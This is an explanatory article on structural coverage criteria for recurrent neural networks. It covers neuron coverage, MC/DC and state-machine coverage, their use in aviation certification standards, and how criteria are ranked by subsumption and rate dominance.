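# Structural coverage criteria for recurrent neural networks, and how they rank by strength

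## What is a coverage criterion, and why does a network with memory need its own?

Structural coverage measures how much of a system's internal structure a set of tests exercises. A coverage criterion lists the items to exercise, such as the statements of a program or the states of a controller, and testers report the share that their tests reached. Engineers developed such criteria for hardware and ordinary software. In 2017 researchers extended the idea to feed-forward neural networks, which process every input from scratch. Criteria for recurrent neural networks, which carry an internal state from one input to the next, began to appear in 2018. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists nearly fifty structural criteria for feed-forward networks but only ten for recurrent ones. Researchers disagree about how the criteria rank in strength and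 whether meeting them helps to find faults.

### Requirements, rates and oracles

A short program is enough to show the parts. A courier charges 5 for a parcel, adds 10 if the parcel weighs more than 20 kilograms, and doubles the basic charge of 5 for express delivery. A programmer writes:

```
cost = 5
if weight > 20:
    cost = cost + 10
if express:
    cost = cost * 2
return cost
```

A test suite is a finite set of inputs to run on the system. In this example, each input is a weight and a yes or no for express. A test requirement is one item that the suite must exercise under a criterion. Statement coverage has one requirement for each of the six statements. Branch coverage has four, because each of the two "if" conditions must be true in at least one test and false in at least one. The coverage rate is the share of requirements that the suite meets, and a suite satisfies a criterion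 when its rate is 100%.

A suite whose only test is a 25-kilogram express parcel executes all six statements and so satisfies statement coverage, but it meets only two of the four branch requirements, a rate of 50%. Whether the test passes depends instead on an oracle, the rule that decides if an output is right. Here the oracle is the price list, which gives 20 for this parcel. The program returns 30 because the programmer doubled the surcharge too, so the test fails and reveals a fault.

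Two other tests, a 25-kilogram ordinary parcel and a 3-kilogram express one, together satisfy both criteria, and the program returns the correct 15 and 10. This suite has full branch coverage but misses a fault that the earlier suite exposes with half as much. A coverage rate therefore doesn't prove that a program is correct. Its plainest use is to show which code the tests never ran. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a program that misbehaves only on the input 0xdeadbeef, which random testing will almost never hit. A coverage report would at least show that the faulty line had never run.

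Neural networks seldom come with a specification of the correct output for each input, so testers use substitute oracles. Pei and colleagues ran several networks trained for the same task and treated disagreement as a sign of error. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017), in *DeepTest*, added rain or fog to road images and checked that a driving network still steered in much the same way. *Coverage Guided Testing for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) counts a test as failed if it lies within a fixed small distance of an example with a known label and the network puts the two in different classes. Such a test is called an adversarial example.

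### A network that carries a state

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through an activation function, for example ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. In a recurrent network some of the inputs are values that the network itself computed one step earlier. Du, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *DeepCruiser*, write this as

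$$(s_{i+1}, y_i) = f(s_i, x_i), \qquad s_0 = 0,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th element of the input sequence, $s_i$ the state before that element arrives, and $y_i$ the output. The same function $f$, with the same weights, applies at every step.

Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, use a toy network with one hidden neuron, whose new state is $\max(0, \text{old state} + \text{input})$ and whose output equals that state:

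| Step | Input | State before | State after, and output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

The input −1 produces the output 1 at step 3, but it would have produced 0 at step 1. A test of a recurrent network is therefore a whole sequence, and the order of its elements matters.

Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the error signal that training sends back through the steps tends to vanish or explode. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) counters this with a second state. Besides the hidden state $h_t$, the vector that the layer outputs at each step and passes to the next, it keeps a longer-lived cell state $c_t$. If $p_t$ is the old hidden state $h_{t-1}$ joined to the new input $x_t$, the equations that Huang and colleagues give amount to three gates,

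$$f_t = \sigma(W_f p_t + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i p_t + b_i), \qquad o_t = \sigma(W_o p_t + b_o),$$

and two updates:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_c p_t + b_c), \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The matrices $W$ and vectors $b$ are learned, and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ outputs values between 0 and 1, which the gates use as scaling factors. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the updated cell state appears in the hidden state.

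Suppose one element of the cell state is 2, its gates are $f = 0.9$, $i = 0.5$ and $o = 0.5$, and the new content is 0.6. The cell state becomes 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.1, and the hidden state becomes 0.5 × tanh(2.1), or about 0.49. The cell state can keep growing over many steps, while the hidden state always stays between −1 and 1.

The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common alternative, has no separate cell state and no output gate. An update gate blends the old hidden state with new content, and a reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into computing that content.

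### Neuron coverage and its refinements

Statement coverage tells a tester almost nothing about a neural network, since nearly every input runs the same lines of arithmetic. For most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly picked input executed 100% of the code and activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed to count the neurons instead. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

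$$\mathrm{NC}(T) = \frac{|\{n \in N : \exists x \in T,\ \phi(x,n) > t\}|}{|N|}$$

Here $T$ is the test suite, $N$ is the set of neurons, and $\phi(x,n)$ is the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* has "for all $x$" instead of "for some $x$". This is evidently a slip, because with "for all $x$" an extra test could never raise coverage, and the paper's method adds tests to raise it.

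A neuron with only two conditions, on and off, is a crude picture of something that outputs a continuous value. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, refined it by first running the training data and recording the lowest and highest output of each neuron, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Their main criteria, beside the original one, are:

| Criterion | What some test must achieve | Requirements per neuron |
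|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | $\phi(x,n) > t$ | 1 |
| k-multisection neuron coverage | $\phi(x,n)$ falls in a given one of $k$ equal sections of $[\mathrm{low}_n, \mathrm{high}_n]$ | $k$ |
| Neuron boundary coverage | $\phi(x,n) > \mathrm{high}_n$; separately, $\phi(x,n) < \mathrm{low}_n$ | 2 |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | $\phi(x,n) > \mathrm{high}_n$ | 1 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | $\phi(x,n)$ is among the $k$ largest outputs in its layer | 1 |

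For example, a neuron might output values from −0.4 to 0.6 in training, then 0.1, 0.15 and 0.7 on three tests. With a threshold of 0, neuron coverage is complete because at least one test output exceeds the threshold. For k-multisection coverage with $k = 5$, the training range is split into five sections, each 0.2 wide. The values 0.1 and 0.15 fall in the same section and 0.7 falls outside the range, so coverage is 20%. Because 0.7 is above the range, it meets one of the two boundary requirements and the single strong-activation requirement.

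The threshold strongly affects neuron coverage, even in networks without recurrence. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, ran the standard 10,000 test images through LeNet-1, a small network for recognising digits. Neuron coverage was 100% at a threshold of 0, 31% at 0.5 and 24% at 0.75.

### What goes wrong when the network is recurrent

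All these formulas assume a fixed list of neurons, each with one output per test, but a neuron in a recurrent network has one output per time step. The obvious fix is to unroll the network by making one copy of it for each time step and feeding each copy's state into the next. The result is an ordinary feed-forward network. Ma and colleagues suggest unrolling in a footnote. Tian and colleagues did it for the one recurrent model among the three driving networks they tested, counting every neuron at every step as a separate neuron.

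On the toy network's four-step sequence, with a threshold of 0, that way of counting gives three active copies out of four, or 75%. On a five-step sequence, the denominator would be five. A hidden layer of 100 units counts as 1,000 neurons on a ten-word sentence and 3,000 on a thirty-word one, so a suite containing both has no natural total. Du and colleagues raised this objection in *DeepCruiser*. Fixing the total at the longest length does not help much, because short tests can never reach the later copies.

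Some requirements also become infeasible, meaning that no input can meet them. Jacoby and colleagues show that if the toy network's inputs stay between −3 and 3, its output after $t$ steps is at most $3t$. If the threshold is 10, the first three copies can never exceed it, so neuron coverage of the five-step unrolling is at most 40%.

The copies in an unrolled recurrent network differ from the layers of a feed-forward network. A layer in an image classifier has a fixed role, such as detecting edges, but the fifth copy of a recurrent network processes whatever comes fifth, which may be a verb in one sentence and an article in the next. Du, Xie and colleagues make this argument against unrolling in *DeepStellar*, and add that very long sequences produce unrolled networks too large to handle.

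A tester could instead count a neuron as covered if it exceeds the threshold at any step. The total is then fixed, but the criterion becomes easier to satisfy as sequences grow longer. The toy network reaches 100% at its first positive input, and the remaining three steps add no coverage.

What counts as a neuron is also ambiguous. In *RNN-Test*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried treating the whole recurrent cell at one step as a single neuron. Their language model had two layers and ran for ten steps, which makes 20 neurons, and at most four inputs covered all of them, even at a threshold of 0.5. If each layer had 200 units, counting each element of the hidden state once would give 400 neurons, and counting it separately at each step would give 4,000. A coverage rate for a recurrent network therefore means little unless the reader knows which total is the denominator.

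Huang and colleagues measured neuron coverage on the elements of the hidden-state vector, and their results are the most detailed evidence on how neuron coverage behaves in LSTMs. They generated 5,000 tests per network by altering seed inputs (2,000 for the lipophilicity model, which predicts a chemical property of molecules), and compared seeds from a single category with seeds from several. If a category represents one function of the network, tests generated from one category should leave many elements uncovered.

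| Network | Neuron coverage, threshold 0: one category | Several categories | Strong activation, bound 0.7: one category | Several categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 93% | 100% | 44% | 80% |
| Film reviews | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Lipophilicity | 81% | 100% | 6% | 66% |
| Video of human actions | 100% | 100% | 6% | 34% |

Neuron coverage is very easy to satisfy at a threshold of 0. Since $h_t$ has the same sign as $c_t$, an element counts as active whenever its cell state is positive. The criterion would be even easier to satisfy on gates, because a sigmoid output is always above 0, so any input would cover every gate.

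The strong-activation columns show that neuron coverage can go from very easy to nearly impossible when the threshold changes by less than one. Huang and colleagues set one upper bound of 0.7 for all neurons, whereas *DeepGauge* derives a separate bound for each neuron from the training data. With a common bound, strong activation coverage is the same as neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.7, which is hard to achieve and close to unattainable on the film-review network. In *RNN-Test*, Guo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the activation functions. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, but tanh and sigmoid confine outputs to a narrow range, which leaves little room for boundary regions or a thousand distinct sections. Huang and colleagues likewise found that the film-review network's values were concentrated in a small interval. Ten-section coverage reached only 37% on that network, compared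 with 88% on the digits.

They also built test suites that reached 100% neuron coverage and were minimal, meaning that removing any test would reduce that coverage. These suites met at most 15% of the requirements of the researchers' own criteria for gates and for change over time. Part of that gap is due to suite size, because a minimal suite for an easy criterion has few tests, and a small suite will meet few of the requirements of a demanding criterion.

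The remaining defect is that neuron coverage ignores order, which a better threshold would not fix. The toy network's state goes from 2 to 1 on inputs 2 and −1, and from 1 to 2 on inputs 1 and 1. Neuron coverage and all its refinements pool these values over the steps, so they score the two tests the same. Unrolling would record which value came first, but each requirement would still concern a single copy, not the change from one value to the next. To require that change, a criterion must refer either to states and the transitions between them, or to the effect of one value on another, as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) does for the conditions in a program. The first option involves grouping nearby hidden-state vectors into abstract states to keep the list finite.

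## What do MC/DC and state-machine coverage require, and why do safety standards use them?

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) comes from aviation, where the software standard DO-178B and its 2011 successor, DO-178C, require it only for software whose failure could be catastrophic. State and transition coverage come from testing circuits and communication protocols. Engineers design the conditions and states that these criteria cover, so they can explain what each one is for. Training produces a neural network's weights without any such explanation, so aviation bodies have had to look for other evidence that a network is safe.

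### From statements to MC/DC

A condition is a true-or-false expression without logical operators, such as `weight > 20`. A decision consists of one or more conditions joined by operators such as "and" and "or". Decisions also occur outside "if" statements, as in the assignment `alarm = hot or smoky`.

*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation engineers, explains the main criteria using the decision "A or B". In the table, TF is a test with A true and B false. The last column gives examples of wrong code that would pass the same tests.

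| Criterion | What the tests must do | Suite for "A or B" | Wrong code that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement | TF | Always true |
| Decision coverage | Make each decision true and false | TF, FF | A |
| Condition coverage | Make each condition true and false | TF, FT | Always true |
| Condition/decision coverage | Do both of these | TT, FF | A; B; A and B |
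| MC/DC | Also show that each condition changes the outcome on its own | TF, FT, FF | Exactly one of A and B |
| Multiple-condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | TT, TF, FT, FF | None |

The full definition of MC/DC also requires tests to use every entry and exit point of the program. MC/DC differs from other criteria by requiring each condition to have an independent effect. Chilenski and Miller (1994), in *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing*, write that running the tests must show that each condition affects the outcome independently and correctly.

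A decision with three conditions shows how testers meet that demand. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use

$$((a > 3) \lor (b = 0)) \land (c \neq 4)$$

and give four combinations of truth values that satisfy MC/DC. The numbers for a, b and c below are one way to produce them.

| Test | a, b, c | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 4 | F | T | F | F |
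| 2 | 5, 1, 0 | T | F | T | T |
| 3 | 0, 1, 0 | F | F | T | F |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0 | F | T | T | T |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in whether a > 3, and their outcomes differ, so this pair shows that the condition independently affects the outcome. Tests 3 and 4 show the same for b = 0, and tests 1 and 4 for c ≠ 4.

Tests 1 and 2 alone satisfy condition coverage and decision coverage. If a programmer had left out the first two conditions and written only `c != 4`, the code would pass both tests but fail test 3. If the programmer had written only `a > 3`, the code would pass the first three tests and fail test 4.

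All four tests would still pass if the programmer had written `a > 4`. MC/DC covers the logic that joins conditions, and any two values on opposite sides of a comparison will satisfy it. Hayhurst and colleagues recommend testing each comparison at its boundary, slightly above it and slightly below it. This limitation affects many conditions in practice. Comparisons of numbers and other non-Boolean values made up about 32% of the conditions in a sample of airborne software that Chilenski analysed for the US Federal Aviation Administration (*An Investigation of Three Forms of the Modified Condition Decision Coverage Criterion*, 2001).

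### Why n + 1 tests, and not 2 to the power n

If the two tests in each condition's pair may differ only in that condition, a decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests. The tests can be drawn as points in a graph, with a line joining the two tests in each pair, which gives n lines. These lines cannot form a loop, because moving along each line changes a different condition, so going round a loop would change each of its conditions exactly once and could not return to the starting test. Without a loop, n lines join at least n + 1 points, so there must be at least n + 1 tests. Chilenski proves the minimum with graphs of this kind.

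Multiple-condition coverage needs $2^n$ tests for an expression with $n$ conditions, which is impractical for long expressions. Chilenski's sample contains 20,256 logical expressions from five airborne systems. All but 296 have five conditions or fewer and so need at most 32 tests each, but the longest has 76 conditions. Hayhurst and colleagues use the example of 36 conditions, which would take nearly 22 years to test exhaustively at 100 tests per second. MC/DC might need only 37 tests for the same expression.

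However, Hayhurst and Veerhusen report in *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* that many developers in an industry survey considered the MC/DC requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

### Conditions that cannot change alone

The pairs in the worked example follow the unique-cause form of MC/DC, in which one condition changes and the others stay fixed. This is impossible for some decisions, such as "(A and B) or (A and C)". DO-178B counts the two occurrences of A as separate conditions, but no test can change one without the other. Chilenski calls two conditions strongly coupled if changing one always changes the other, and weakly coupled if changing one sometimes changes the other. The conditions x = 0 and x = 1 are weakly coupled because moving x from 0 to 1 changes both, while moving it from 0 to 2 changes only the first.

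Masking MC/DC solves most of these cases by letting other conditions change as long as their changes cannot affect the outcome. If B is true and C is false, "A and C" is false whatever A is, so changing A shows only the effect of its first occurrence.

Masking also gives testers more freedom when conditions are not coupled. Tests 1 and 2 of the worked example differ in all three conditions, but "(a > 3) or (b = 0)" is true in both, so only c ≠ 4 can explain the different outcomes. The two tests form a masking pair for that condition, but not a unique-cause pair. The condition c ≠ 4 has three unique-cause pairs and nine masking pairs.

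In theory, this freedom allows much smaller test suites. If k tests make a decision true and k make it false, they form $k^2$ pairs with opposite outcomes, and at best each pair shows the effect of a different condition. The minimum for n conditions then falls from n + 1 tests to $2\sqrt{n}$, rounded up. For 76 conditions, that is 18 tests instead of 77. In real code, such a reduction is rarely possible. Among the 20,030 expressions with up to six conditions that masking MC/DC could handle, Chilenski found only 85 that needed fewer than n + 1 tests.

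To check whether fewer tests would miss more errors, Chilenski used a simple model. With n conditions there are $2^{2^n}$ possible Boolean functions. After M different tests, $2^{2^n-M}$ of them still agree with every correct answer, and one of these is the intended function. If the programmer has written some other function at random, the tests detect it with probability

$$P(n,M) = 1 - \frac{2^{2^n-M}-1}{2^{2^n}}$$

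For four conditions, five tests give about 97% and four tests about 94%. Two tests, the minimum for decision coverage, give about 75%. Chilenski concluded that masking MC/DC should be preferred, and DO-178C later widened its definition of MC/DC to allow it.

Chilenski points out that the model has an important weakness because it depends only on the number of tests. Any five different tests score the same, whether or not they satisfy MC/DC. The report leaves open whether MC/DC would detect real programming errors better than the same number of randomly chosen tests.

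MC/DC also depends on how a programmer writes the code. Hayhurst and colleagues compare the two lines `A = B or C` and `E = A and D` with the single line `E = (B or C) and D`, which computes the same result. The tests TFT, FTF and FFT, which give the values of B, C and D in order, satisfy MC/DC on the two short lines. They do not satisfy it on the single line, because no test shows C making E true.

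### States, transitions and sequences

A finite-state machine has a fixed list of states. Each input moves it from its current state to a next state, which may be the same one, and may produce an output. Hardware designers describe controllers this way, and protocol designers use the same form for the stages of a connection. A turnstile is a small example:

| Current state | Input | What happens | Next state |
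|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Push | Stays shut | Locked |
| Locked | Coin | Unlocks | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Coin | Nothing | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | Push | Opens once | Locked |

State coverage requires the tests to visit both states, which a single coin does. Transition coverage requires them to exercise all four rows of the table. The sequence push, coin, coin, push covers the rows in order.

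Suppose a faulty turnstile stores the second coin as credit for another visitor. The sequence push, coin, coin, push covers every transition, but the turnstile behaves correctly at each step, so the test misses the fault. The turnstile ends in the wrong state, and the test stops before that state can affect its behavior. One more push would reveal the fault, because the gate would open when it should stay shut.

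*Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) described coverage of longer sequences of transitions. The turnstile has eight possible pairs of successive transitions and sixteen possible triples. A suite can cover all eight pairs and still miss the stored coin, for instance if its tests always stop after the inputs coin, coin, push. A suite that covers every triple will detect it, because one of the triples is a coin in the unlocked state followed by two pushes. However, the number of sequences grows rapidly with their length, since a machine with s states and i inputs has $s \cdot i^k$ sequences of k transitions.

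Chow also proposed a more efficient method, which adds inputs to the end of each test to identify the state the machine has reached. For the turnstile, one push is enough, since the gate opens only if it is unlocked. The method finds every wrong output and every wrong next state if the tester can reset the machine, has a complete specification without redundant states, and sets a correct upper limit on the number of states in the implementation. The faulty turnstile has three states, so a suite built for at most two could miss the fault.

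A state machine's design lists its states and specifies how to tell them apart. A recurrent network has no such list or specification, so testers must construct the states themselves.

### What aviation uses coverage for

DO-178B sets its coverage requirements according to how serious a software failure would be. DO-178C keeps the same assignment.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Required structural coverage |
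|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | Statement |
| D | Minor | None |

Another objective, for levels A to C, concerns how parts of a program exchange data and control. None of the coverage objectives refers to the states or transitions of a state machine.

Engineers first write tests from the software's requirements and check that every requirement has adequate tests. They then measure which parts of the code those tests exercised. Chilenski shows why the second step is necessary with a program that takes three side lengths and reports whether they form an equilateral, isosceles or scalene triangle, or no triangle. One programmer might first check that the sides can form a triangle, then find its type. Another might find the type first, then make a separate validity check for each type. A suite whose only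 invalid example has sides 1, 2 and 5 would exercise the first programmer's validity check but only one of the second programmer's three, and the tester could not learn from the requirements that the other two exist.

A coverage report may show unexercised code for several reasons. The testers may have missed part of a requirement. The programmer may have made a design decision that nobody wrote down, in which case the requirements are incomplete. Or the code may serve no intended purpose, and engineers should remove it or show that it cannot run in service. Finding code with no intended purpose is a major reason for measuring coverage, because tests written from requirements aren't designed to find functions that the requirements never mention.

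Writing an extra test from the code is not enough to fix a coverage gap. Such a test cannot reveal a requirement that the programmer forgot to implement, and the tester may assume that whatever the code does is correct. In the earlier courier program, a tester who worked out the expected price from the code would write down 30 for the heavy express parcel, and the faulty program would pass.

Chilenski treats structural coverage mainly as a check on the development process, with error detection as a secondary benefit. Research on neural networks usually reverses these priorities. Sun and colleagues, for example, judge their criteria partly by how well the criteria lead to adversarial examples. A criterion that leads to few adversarial examples could still expose gaps in a test suite, but those gaps would be useful only if someone could explain what they meant.

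### Code coverage and learned weights

Nearly every input runs all of a neural network's code, so statement coverage is of little use. Decision coverage and MC/DC are hardly better, because the weights are data that the program loads and the code contains few decisions. These decisions are when to end each loop and, with ReLU, whether a sum is negative. One input sequence that produces both a positive and a negative sum can therefore give this code full statement, decision and MC/DC coverage. Replacing the trained weights with random numbers would make the network useless but leave the coverage almost unchanged.

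If a network learned the courier's prices, the 20-kilogram limit would be implicit in the combined effect of many weights, rather than written as a condition in the code. More generally, Sun and colleagues point out that a network's control flow does not represent what it learned in training. Usman and colleagues add that almost every test exercises almost every neuron, and that behaviour changes because the neurons' values change. Executing a neuron in one test therefore gives little evidence of how it behaves on other inputs.

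Coverage is useful in aviation because it is linked to requirements. Neuron coverage lacks this link, as do versions of MC/DC that treat a neuron as a decision and the neurons feeding it as conditions. If no test activates a neuron, engineers usually cannot tell whether they have omitted a test, missed a requirement or found an unintended function. They also cannot remove the neuron as dead code, because it may matter on untested inputs.

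The joint aviation committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, which is drafting a standard for machine learning, describes the same problem. According to *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of that standard, people cannot directly understand a learned model's complex design or trace its low-level design to functional needs, though traditional certification assumes they can do both. An earlier paper from the committee, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, is a gap analysis of why existing standards cannot be relied on for AI.

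### What machine-learning guidance asks for

The new standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is unfinished. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

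In August 2025, the draft contained requirements for performance, data quality and the development process. SAE International and EUROCAE describe safety in machine learning in terms of performance at set thresholds and acceptable error. Their list of safeguards omits coverage of neurons or any other structure inside the model.

The draft also limits where developers may use machine learning. The first issue covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. This alone does not exclude recurrent networks, because their weights can stay fixed while their hidden state changes. For airborne systems, the draft applies only up to level C. In conventional software, level C requires statement coverage, level B adds decision coverage, and level A adds MC/DC. Because the first issue excludes level A systems, the committee has not had to find a substitute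 for MC/DC.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing rules in parallel and has so far issued its guidance as a concept paper. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) dates the second issue to March 2024. The latest issue appeared in June 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it extends the agency's work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

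EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. It describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. They contain general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them, according to Ryan. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation; Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, wrote that it was planned for 2026. These public descriptions cover only broad subjects, so they do not show whether the detailed specifications mention neuron-level coverage.

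ISO/IEC TR 29119-11, a 2020 technical report on testing AI-based systems, includes neuron coverage and sign-sign coverage among its measures for neural networks. Because it is a technical report, it imposes no requirements. ISO and IEC have since started a separate series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119, and in 2024 ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on AI safety in road vehicles.

In 2022, Usman and colleagues expected structural criteria for networks to be more likely than other measures to enter certification, because these criteria resemble ones engineers already use. But so far, the aviation committee's draft applies structural coverage only to the conventional software around the model, and calls for evaluating the model by its data and performance.

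## What does it mean for one criterion to be stronger than another?

Criterion A is stronger than criterion B if every test suite that satisfies A also satisfies B, whatever system is being tested. Researchers call this relation subsumption. For example, aviation standards require MC/DC for the most critical software because it is stronger than decision coverage. Subsumption compares criteria only at 100% coverage, and it does not determine which criterion finds more faults.

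### Subsumption and the classical ranking

Proving that A subsumes B requires an argument that holds for every system, while one suite that satisfies A but not B on a single system is enough to disprove it. *An Applicable Family of Data Flow Testing Criteria* (Frankl and Weyuker, 1988) calls this relation inclusion, and calls it strict if, on at least one program, some suite satisfies the weaker criterion but not the stronger one.

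Subsumption is reflexive, because every criterion subsumes itself. It is also transitive, meaning that if A subsumes B and B subsumes C, then A subsumes C. But it is only a partial ranking, because many pairs of criteria are incomparable, meaning that neither subsumes the other.

MC/DC subsumes both condition coverage and decision coverage. For each condition, it requires two tests that show the condition changes the decision's outcome. The condition has opposite values in the two tests, and so does the decision. A suite that satisfies MC/DC therefore makes every condition and every decision true in at least one test and false in another.

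Condition coverage and decision coverage are incomparable, meaning that neither guarantees the other. For the decision "A or B", the tests TF (A true, B false) and FT give each condition both values, but the decision is true both times, so they satisfy only condition coverage. The tests TF and FF produce both outcomes of the decision, but B is never true, so they satisfy only decision coverage.

Decision coverage subsumes statement coverage in a program with a single entry point and at least one decision. Without a decision, an empty test suite satisfies decision coverage but runs no statements. Frankl and Weyuker avoid the same problem by excluding programs that have no conditional statement or loop. Condition coverage does not subsume statement coverage. For the decision "A or B", the tests TF and FT satisfy condition coverage because they make each condition both true and false, but they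 never reach an "else" part that runs only when "A or B" is false.

### Why transition coverage subsumes state coverage

Transition coverage subsumes state coverage if every state is at the start or end of some transition. A suite that satisfies transition coverage exercises every transition, and a test that exercises a transition visits the states at both ends. The suite therefore visits every state, so it also satisfies state coverage.

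The reverse is false. A single coin takes the turnstile through both of its states but exercises only one of its four transitions.

The proof fails if a state belongs to no transition. This could happen if a tester listed the states and transitions of a recurrent network from recorded runs but left out the all-zero state in which every run begins. A one-element input sequence would then add a state to the list but no transition. If no other run visited that state, a suite could cover all the listed transitions without visiting it.

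### Two meanings of "weaker"

Papers on neural networks use "weaker" in two senses, one of which is based on subsumption. Sun and colleagues use this sense when they call a criterion $M_1$ weaker than $M_2$ if, for every test suite, coverage below 100% on $M_1$ implies coverage below 100% on $M_2$. This means that $M_2$ subsumes $M_1$, since any test suite that reaches 100% on $M_2$ also reaches 100% on $M_1$.

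Huang and colleagues use a more demanding definition than subsumption. They call criterion A weaker than criterion B if every test suite's coverage rate on A is at least as high as its rate on B. This relation, rate dominance, applies to incomplete suites as well as complete ones. It implies subsumption, because a suite that scores 100% on B must also score 100% on A.

Subsumption does not imply rate dominance. A machine with four states, numbered 0 to 3, and six transitions (0-0, 0-1, 1-0, 1-1, 1-2 and 2-3) provides a counterexample. Each row below is a suite with one test.

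| States visited, in order | State coverage | Transition coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |

Transition coverage subsumes state coverage because every state is an endpoint of some transition. But rate dominance fails, because the tests in the middle two rows have a lower rate on state coverage, the weaker criterion, than on transition coverage. Four of the six transitions run between states 0 and 1, so a test that never leaves those two states can cover most of the transitions while missing half of the states.

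Rate dominance does hold for some machines. Suppose that a machine has $n$ states and that exactly $k$ transitions start in each of them, which makes $kn$ transitions in all. A suite that exercises $m$ transitions must visit at least $m/k$ states, since no state can be the start of more than $k$ of them. Therefore

$$\text{state coverage} \;\geq\; \frac{m/k}{n} \;=\; \frac{m}{kn} \;=\; \text{transition coverage}.$$

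The turnstile meets this condition because both of its states accept both inputs. The four-state machine does not, because state 0 has two outgoing transitions, state 1 has three, state 2 has one and state 3 has none.

The result also depends on which transitions the tester counts. If the tester counted all 16 ordered pairs of states, four transitions would start in each state and rate dominance would hold again. The test 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 would then score 25% on transitions and 50% on states. But no suite could reach 100% transition coverage, because the machine cannot make ten of the 16 transitions.

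Huang and colleagues claim their ranking only under "ideal parameter settings" for values such as thresholds, and don't specify which settings are ideal. They also warn that the coverage rates in their own experiments may not follow the ranking. This matters to testers because real suites seldom reach 100%. If two suites each reach 80%, one on transitions and the other on states, subsumption alone gives no reason to prefer either.

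Some measures have no 100% level, so subsumption cannot rank them. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues raise this objection to Neural Coverage, a 2023 measure with no upper limit, in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026). For a single neuron, Neural Coverage equals the variance of the neuron's outputs. Two tests with outputs 10 and −10 score 100, but adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the score to 62.5. A coverage rate based on a fixed list of requirements cannot fall when tests are added, because a new test cannot undo what earlier tests covered.

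Neural Coverage's designers proposed updating the score only when a test raises it. The score then depends on the order of the tests. For example, the same four outputs give 100 if the tests with outputs 10 and −10 come first, and 62.5 if they come last. When Kim and colleagues shuffled standard sets of test images 20 times, the lowest score for one network was 10.42% below the highest.

### Requirements that no test can meet

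Subsumption is of little use to a tester when the stronger criterion includes an infeasible requirement. Frankl and Weyuker give the example of a loop that always runs exactly five times. Path coverage requires a test for every route through the program's flow graph, including routes that go through the loop four or six times. No input can follow those routes, so even a suite containing every possible input would not satisfy path coverage.

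On such a program, path coverage subsumes every other criterion vacuously. No suite satisfies path coverage, so no suite can satisfy it while failing another criterion. The same would happen in the four-state machine if the requirements included a transition from state 3 to state 0 that no input could produce. Transition coverage would still formally subsume state coverage, but testers could not use it to guarantee that every state had been visited.

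Frankl and Weyuker define a feasible version of each criterion by removing the infeasible requirements from its list. Every program then has some test suite that satisfies the criterion, but no algorithm can determine for every program and suite whether the suite satisfies it, because no algorithm can identify the feasible requirements of every program.

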